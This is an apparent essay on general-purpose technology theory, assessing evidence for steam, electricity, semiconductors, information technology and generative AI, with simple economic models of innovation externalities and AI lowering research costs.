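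According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, as one would expect if a shared technology was responsible. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, began to rise, and it rose more in the industries that electrified more.

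The labour market was changing too. The First World War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became more careful about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes combined with electrification. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economic historian Richard Langlois is more sceptical, and thinks America's willingness to let new firms and methods destroy old ones may explain the broad growth of the 1920s better than electrification or the car does.

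Other countries electrified too, so evidence from them should help to separate these explanations. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* finds no general boost to productivity from electric power in the five countries it covers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan). This counts against the idea that electrification is enough to produce a surge like the American one. It is less damaging to the 1992 paper, in which the size of the gain depends on what users do with the technology.

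*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) reports a more favourable result from Sweden, where electrification clearly raised output per unit of energy in the broad branches of industry that used electricity for several purposes. This measure is narrower than total factor productivity, but the pattern is the one the theory predicts. More recent work studies regions instead of countries and industries. Petralia (2021), in *GPTs and growth*, examines the adoption of electrical and electronic technologies in American counties in the 1920s, whereas most earlier research measured the spread of electricity use. Studying adoption seems a better way to examine complementarity, since a factory can use electric power without changing anything else.

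### The patent test

The most direct challenge to electricity's status as a general-purpose technology came from Moser and Nicholas's *Was electricity a general purpose technology?* (2004). They compared electrical patents owned by publicly traded American companies in the 1920s with the companies' chemical, mechanical and other patents. They reasoned that later inventors in many different fields should cite the patents behind a general-purpose technology.

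They measured this spread with an index of concentration. In the usual version, a patent's generality is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each field's share of the citations it receives. A patent whose citations all come from one field scores 0, and one whose citations come equally from four fields scores 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75.

The electrical patents scored lower on generality than the others, received fewer citations each, and saw those citations decline sooner. They did look unusually original, because they rarely cited earlier patents. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

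Bekar and colleagues reply that patent citations are a poor record of which technologies depend on which. The inventor of a vacuum cleaner or a radio had no need to cite a patent on electricity, although neither product works without it. Citations may even become rarer as a technology becomes more familiar. One of the most general patents in the sample was for an electrical contact made of a silver-copper alloy. Moser and Nicholas stressed the chemical discovery behind it, but Bekar and colleagues count it as part of electrical technology. They also object that the sample leaves out computers and communications, and that many elements of the redesigned factory were never patented.

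The point about factories seems to me the strongest, because it concerns the change that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used to illustrate complementarity. The timing of the citations is also a problem. The generality scores rely on citations from 1976 to 2002, so a patent from the 1920s counted only if inventors were still citing it half a century later.

Bekar and colleagues go too far, though, when they argue that failing to find the traits can never show that a technology is not general-purpose, just as failing to find an angel does not prove that there are none. If no result could count against electricity being general-purpose, favourable results would do little to support it. The test did provide some evidence, though weak, that electricity is not general-purpose.

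The evidence that electricity was pervasive is very strong, and the evidence that it kept improving is good, since motors became more efficient and power became cheaper for decades. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004) rate electricity as more pervasive than information technology, but rate it lower on improvement and on generating new inventions. The history of the factory is persuasive evidence of complementarity, but nobody has measured how much extra research better motors led to.

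### Does a new technology slow growth first?

Both technologies took decades to bring their economic benefits, and some economists have built the delay into their models. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), which first appeared as a working paper in 1994, Helpman and Trajtenberg assume that a new general-purpose technology is of little use until firms have developed enough compatible inputs for it. Growth then comes in cycles. In the first phase of each cycle, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while people develop the new inputs. Growth speeds up in the second phase.

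An example with invented numbers shows how a better technology can reduce output at first. Suppose 100 workers produce one unit each, and 10 of them leave production to develop inputs for a new technology. Output falls to 90. When the inputs are ready, the 10 return to production and all 100 workers make 1.2 units each, so output rises to 120. During the first phase the economy is investing, but the results do not yet appear in its output.

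American electrification seems to fit the pattern well, since productivity grew slowly before 1919 and quickly afterwards. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), who date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930, also found that productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of electricity and information technology than at other times. But electrification probably doesn't explain the whole slow phase, because early investment in it was too small to hold back the whole economy. By Devine's figures, electric motors supplied only about 15,000 of the 5.8 million horsepower in American manufacturing in 1889, and even in 1900 their share was under 5 per cent.

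Bekar and colleagues answer that the slowdown comes from the extra assumptions of models like this one, not from the concept of a general-purpose technology. The early models allow only one such technology at a time, and they assume that everybody recognises it on arrival and can foresee its value. In practice several overlap, and one may be speeding up growth while another is still absorbing investment. In simulations of a later model by Carlaw and Lipsey, which allows for overlap, the effects usually cancel out in the national figures, and slowdowns and surges occur only in some circumstances. Historically, there was no clear slowdown before the benefits of railways and lasers arrived.

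Steam does not show the predicted wave very clearly either. Some economists had blamed a supposed slowdown in late-Victorian Britain on the gap between the age of steam and the age of electricity. Crafts found that the growing use of steam engines added 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in industrial output per worker between 1830 and 1870, and 0.20 points between 1870 and 1910. Because steam's contribution rose in the later period, any slowdown in industry then was not caused by a lack of further uses for steam.

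In the 1992 paper, "too little, too late" means relative to the social optimum, so a long wait does not by itself show that the market was too slow. An owner who kept a sound old factory until it wore out may have been doing what was best for both himself and society. To show that electrification came too late, researchers would have to find improvements that were worth their cost to producers and users together, but that neither side made because the other would have received too much of the gain. The studies of steam and electricity measure how long the benefits took to arrive, but they do not separate delay of this kind from delay due to the ordinary cost of replacing old equipment.

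## Semiconductors and AI: the cases from computing

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg took most of their detailed examples from semiconductors, which were still spreading in 1992, when steam and electricity were already historical cases. Binary logic, the generic function of chips, consists of operations on signals that have only two values, such as on and off. Its use in banking is easy to understand, since people already thought of accounting as a kind of computing, but its use in mixing fuel with air in a car engine is less obvious.

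### Why circuits replaced gears

According to the paper, nearly every machine turns an input into a result through a series of steps. A mechanical watch turns the force of a spring into a display of the time, and a washing machine turns the motion of a motor into a sequence of movements and valve openings. Binary circuits can carry out or imitate most of these steps.

Electronic circuits often do the work of mechanical parts wastefully. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg borrow an example from a 1975 electronics textbook by Thomas Blakeslee. Gears in a clock slow a fast movement down to the pace of the hands. Gears vary in size and number of teeth, so no factory can mass-produce one standard gear for everybody. The electronic equivalent is a chain of flip-flops, simple circuits that each halve the frequency of a signal. The crystal in a typical quartz watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, and 15 flip-flops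 in a row reduce this to one pulse a second. The design uses many parts, but they are identical, and computers and tape drives use the same ones. Manufacturers could therefore make flip-flops in such volumes that the wasteful design became the cheaper one.

The argument also requires costs to fall steeply as volume grows. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought chip-making was unusual in this respect, because manufacturers kept learning to get more out of the process. They doubted that gears would have become cheaper nearly as fast, even if engineers could have standardised them.

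According to the 1992 paper, a chip held a handful of components in the early 1960s, over 100,000 in the early 1980s and a million by the early 1990s. A kilobit of memory, about a thousand binary digits, cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than one cent some twenty years later. Some of the paper's figures are imprecise. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg write that the number of components had doubled every year for over 25 years, which would have multiplied it by a factor of more than 30 million. Going from five components to a million is a 200,000-fold increase, or one doubling about every 20 months. Even at that rate, chips improved much faster than steam engines, which took more than a century to cut their coal use per horsepower-hour by a factor of six.

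### Large buyers and announced chips

Chipmakers needed customers while chips were still expensive. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Defense Department wanted components well beyond what manufacturers could yet make. It paid high prices and took on part of the risk by assuring them that it would buy. Other users later benefited from the better chips, which is an example of the horizontal externality. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought it was a coincidence that this buyer was a government. The Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones, and the computer company IBM also contributed directly to fundamental advances. In the nineteenth century, demand from railways and steamships had similarly led suppliers to improve their materials.

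Such a buyer helps others only if it wants something generally useful. An army that cared only about making chips resistant to radiation would have done little to help hearing-aid makers. The paper doesn't estimate how much later cheap chips would have arrived without these buyers, so the history illustrates the externality but does not measure it.

IBM and the telephone company AT&T had also been big enough to encourage other firms to develop products that fitted their plans. As competition weakened them, the industry turned to alliances, standards committees and announcements in the trade press. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg reproduce an April 1991 *Business Week* table listing Intel's microprocessors, including two that did not exist yet. Intel planned to release the 586 in 1992, with 2 million transistors and at least twice the performance of the 486. Computer makers could start designing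 machines for it, although some work had to wait until they could test the chip. Intel also made other parts for personal computers at no profit, partly to learn from its customers what the next microprocessor should include.

This forecast was useful but not very accurate. The chip came out in March 1993 as the Pentium, with 3.1 million transistors, so a computer maker that had relied on the announcement would have prepared too early and for too small a chip.

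### Faster improvement, slower spread

Jovanovic and Rousseau date each technology's era from the year it reached 1 per cent of use in the median industry, 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. The price of information technology then fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, but information technology spread more slowly and less evenly. By 1975 it made up over 5 per cent of the capital stock in six of 62 industries, while some others hardly adopted it until after 1985.

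They suggest that the falling price may have slowed adoption, since a buyer who expects a much cheaper computer next year has a reason to wait. In the 1992 model, a better or cheaper technology always brings in more users. That is true of improvements that have already happened, but expected improvements can delay adoption.

Jovanovic and Rousseau also found a stronger productivity slowdown in the computer era than in the electrical one. Computers cannot have started the slowdown, though, because productivity growth began to decline more than a decade before 1971.

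### Co-invention

Bresnahan attributes the slow gains to co-invention, the further inventing that users must do before they benefit from the technology. In *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* (2002), he explained that a company that buys a computer system also has to write programs for it, train its staff, find a business purpose for the system and often redesign people's jobs. He estimated that buyers spent roughly three to ten times as much as sellers on technical invention such as software, and that inventing the new business uses and work processes cost perhaps three to ten times as much as all the technical invention combined. These very rough figures imply that users spent between 15 and 120 dollars on invention for every dollar that sellers spent. A policy aimed only at chip companies would miss nearly all the innovation that the chips made possible.

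In Bresnahan's account, early adopters of a new business technology typically struggle for about five years. Others follow over perhaps another five, helped by consultants and by employees who change jobs. Each company therefore has a reason to let its rivals go first. The 1992 model does not include this externality, because the benefit passes only from early users to later ones and does not depend on the quality of the chips. Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein found that, when large organisations switched to new kinds of computer system around 1990, those that could switch most easily moved first, rather than those with the most to gain.

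Co-invention can also fail. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals with many health-technology workers nearby eventually reduced their costs. Those without such workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

The best evidence across whole industries comes from Basu and Fernald (2008), in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*. In standard growth theory, cheap computers raise output per hour in the industries that buy them, because each worker has more equipment, but should raise total factor productivity only in the industries that make computers. Basu and Fernald began with the puzzle that American data do not fit this second prediction.

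| Growth of total factor productivity (per cent a year) | 1987–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries producing information technology | 6.84 | 14.85 | 9.39 |
| All other private non-farm industries | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.98 |

Basu and Fernald attribute the late acceleration in the other industries to co-invention. As in Helpman and Trajtenberg's cycle, measured productivity falls while firms reorganise and rises afterwards, because statisticians do not count as output the knowledge that employees are building up. Measured productivity should therefore be strong in industries that invested heavily in information technology in the past, and weaker in those investing heavily now.

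Basu and Fernald tested this on 37 industries by comparing the change in each industry's productivity growth after 2000 with its earlier and current investment in information technology, weighted by the technology's share of output. Both effects had the predicted sign. The coefficient was 7.15 (standard error 2.27) on earlier investment and −5.12 (standard error 3.03) on current investment. The second estimate is much less certain, though it became firmer when they left out unusual industries. The benefits seemed to take 5 to 15 years. They warn that these are correlations, and that theory gives little guidance on how long the lag should be.

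This is good support for innovational complementarity, but it doesn't show that markets innovate too little. The data could look the same without any externality if every firm paid for its own reorganisation and kept all the benefits. Basu and Fernald think some of the knowledge probably spills over to other firms, but their method cannot separate the two explanations.

### Two views of AI from the paper's authors

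Bresnahan and Trajtenberg both later applied the idea of general-purpose technologies to AI. In *AI as the next GPT* (2018), Trajtenberg assumed that AI could become one in the foreseeable future, and asked who would lose from it. The 1992 model cannot be used to answer that question, because it adds up the gains of producers and users and has no workers in it. Trajtenberg wanted governments to favour "human-enhancing" innovations, which extend what people can do, over "human-replacing" ones, and to raise the standards of low-paid caring work so that those workers could use AI. He cited American nursing as a precedent. In 1946, Trajtenberg writes, nurses earned a third as much as women in the garment industry, but a 1964 law helped to turn nursing into an academic profession, and pay and the use of technology rose.

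Bresnahan was more doubtful that AI had got that far. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he argued that AI's early commercial uses were extremely profitable but narrow, and that it needed some new innovations to become general-purpose. Early users had succeeded where they did not have to transform their businesses first, but wider use would require that transformation.

He put it more bluntly on a panel that year, in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said AI use was "extremely deep and extremely narrow", with stunning applications in a couple of dozen companies, and that so far it mostly continued the computer revolution. Firms had started with predictions such as which advertisement a Facebook user would click on, because those were the most valuable to the firms themselves. Bresnahan would have picked a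 different problem first to promote economic growth. He thought AI might spread faster if software companies built it into products that ordinary firms already used, much as graphical interfaces had helped the personal computer spread.

### AI and the three traits

*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis, 2023) was an early attempt to test for pervasiveness. It used online job postings to compare machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, with other emerging technologies. It found that machine learning and related data-science tools were relatively likely to qualify as general purpose technologies. Job postings are useful because they appear before a technology has had time to affect productivity. However, they show which skills employers want, not whether the people hired invent anything.

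That work began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, widely popular. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) assess generative AI on each trait in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*.

Surveys differ on how pervasive AI is. A Census Bureau survey found that about 17 per cent of American firms used some kind of AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey in November 2025 gave 88 per cent, but many of its respondents worked for large corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13 per cent used it daily. In May 2026, 31 per cent of job postings in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors. AI has spread beyond Bresnahan's couple of dozen companies, but its use is still very uneven.

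The evidence is strongest for improvement. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the type of chip that now runs most AI, could do 0.3 trillion operations a second. In 2024 a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion, so a dollar bought almost 60 times as much computing speed. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training AI models about every eight months through 2024.

As evidence of complementarity, Baily and colleagues list many spin-off innovations, including ChatGPT, assistants built into office software, AI agents that handle medical paperwork, and Claude Code, which lets programmers hand over whole coding tasks. This is a lot of invention in a short time, but much of it came from AI developers and software companies. Uses in robotics, factory maintenance and drug discovery are better evidence of innovation by the industries that buy the technology, but there are fewer of them. Baily and colleagues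 also counted the public companies that mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors. The number jumped in 2023, but only to about 60 a quarter.

They conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, which seems about right. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) drop the qualification in a shorter article, *Generative AI*, writing that emerging evidence "indicates" that it is one. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, an OECD working paper, reaches a similar conclusion but warns that productivity gains may take time. Baily and colleagues add that the effect of older digital technologies on growth may be fading. If so, AI could be as important as those technologies were and still only keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

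### A technology or a system?

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, think that AI is the wrong kind of thing to be a general-purpose technology. Part of their case is that AI had many uses but few firms used it much, and they cite a survey for 2017 in which only 2.8 per cent of American firms were using or even testing machine learning. The newer figures make this point out of date, even if the surveys are not strictly comparable. They also object that AI has close substitutes, since people or older software can do the same tasks, but steam engines had a close substitute too, in the waterwheel.

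Vannuccini and Prytkova's better argument is that AI is a combination of algorithms, computing power and data rather than one technology, and that different users need different things from each. Makers of self-driving cars want accurate algorithms and chips that use little energy, while drug companies want algorithms whose results can be explained, and access to medical data. Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore prefer to call AI a large technical system, a term for infrastructure whose parts have to develop together. They kept this view in a 2024 journal version.

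The two descriptions are probably compatible. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of a large technical system by studying electric power networks, and electricity is also a standard example of a general-purpose technology. But the objection counts against the 1992 model, in which a single producer chooses a single level of quality. If chip designers, model developers and owners of data each control part of the technology, an improvement by one of them also benefits the others. The vertical externality therefore exists among producers as well as between producers and users.

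### When the technology lowers the cost of inventing

Vannuccini and Prytkova also point out that AI is used in research itself, for example to search for promising drugs. They and Baily and colleagues therefore consider it an invention of a method of inventing, a term Griliches used for hybrid corn. In the 1992 model, the cost of a sector's research, C(T), does not depend on the quality of the shared technology, z. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg acknowledged in a footnote that it might, but left this out because "it does not alter the analysis".

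They were right about the direction of the result. With a cost of C(z, T) that falls as z rises, a sector raises T until

∂π/∂T = ∂C(z, T)/∂T.

If a higher z also makes each further step in T cheaper, it raises the left side and lowers the right. The sector responds more strongly, and its reaction function still slopes upward. The market still innovates too little, and no single price can give both sides of the market the right incentive.

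However, the size of the shortfall can change a great deal. In the earlier example with eight sectors and a price of 1/2, suppose each sector's research cost is T³/(3z) instead of T³/3. The market then reaches z = 2.83 and T = 2, up from z = 2 and T = 1. The social optimum rises much further, from z = 4 and T = 2 to about 10.7 for both, so the market achieves only 15 per cent of the possible surplus, compared with half before. A better technology now saves its users research money, but the producer gains from this only through any extra sales that follow.

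AI also speeds up research on AI, since developers use it to write code and run experiments for the next models. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention a similar force in another footnote, "learning by inventing", in which one invention within a general-purpose technology makes the next one cheaper. They omitted this too, and their dynamic model has no research costs that it could reduce.

In a simple extension with feedback, the producer and the eight sectors take turns, each looking only at the current turn, and the sectors' research costs are back at T³/3. Without the feedback, quality settles at 2. If the producer's cost of reaching any given quality is divided by the quality it already has, quality settles at 8. If the cost is divided by existing quality raised to the power of 1.5, quality keeps growing by 68 per cent every turn. Whether growth levels off therefore depends on how much current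 AI reduces the cost of better AI, and on whether scarce chips or slow experiments limit the saving. A single far-sighted producer would take its own future savings into account, so this feedback creates a new externality only if rival developers learn from each other's work. Even if quality grew endlessly, the sectors' own technology would advance by only 30 per cent a turn, because their research would not get cheaper.
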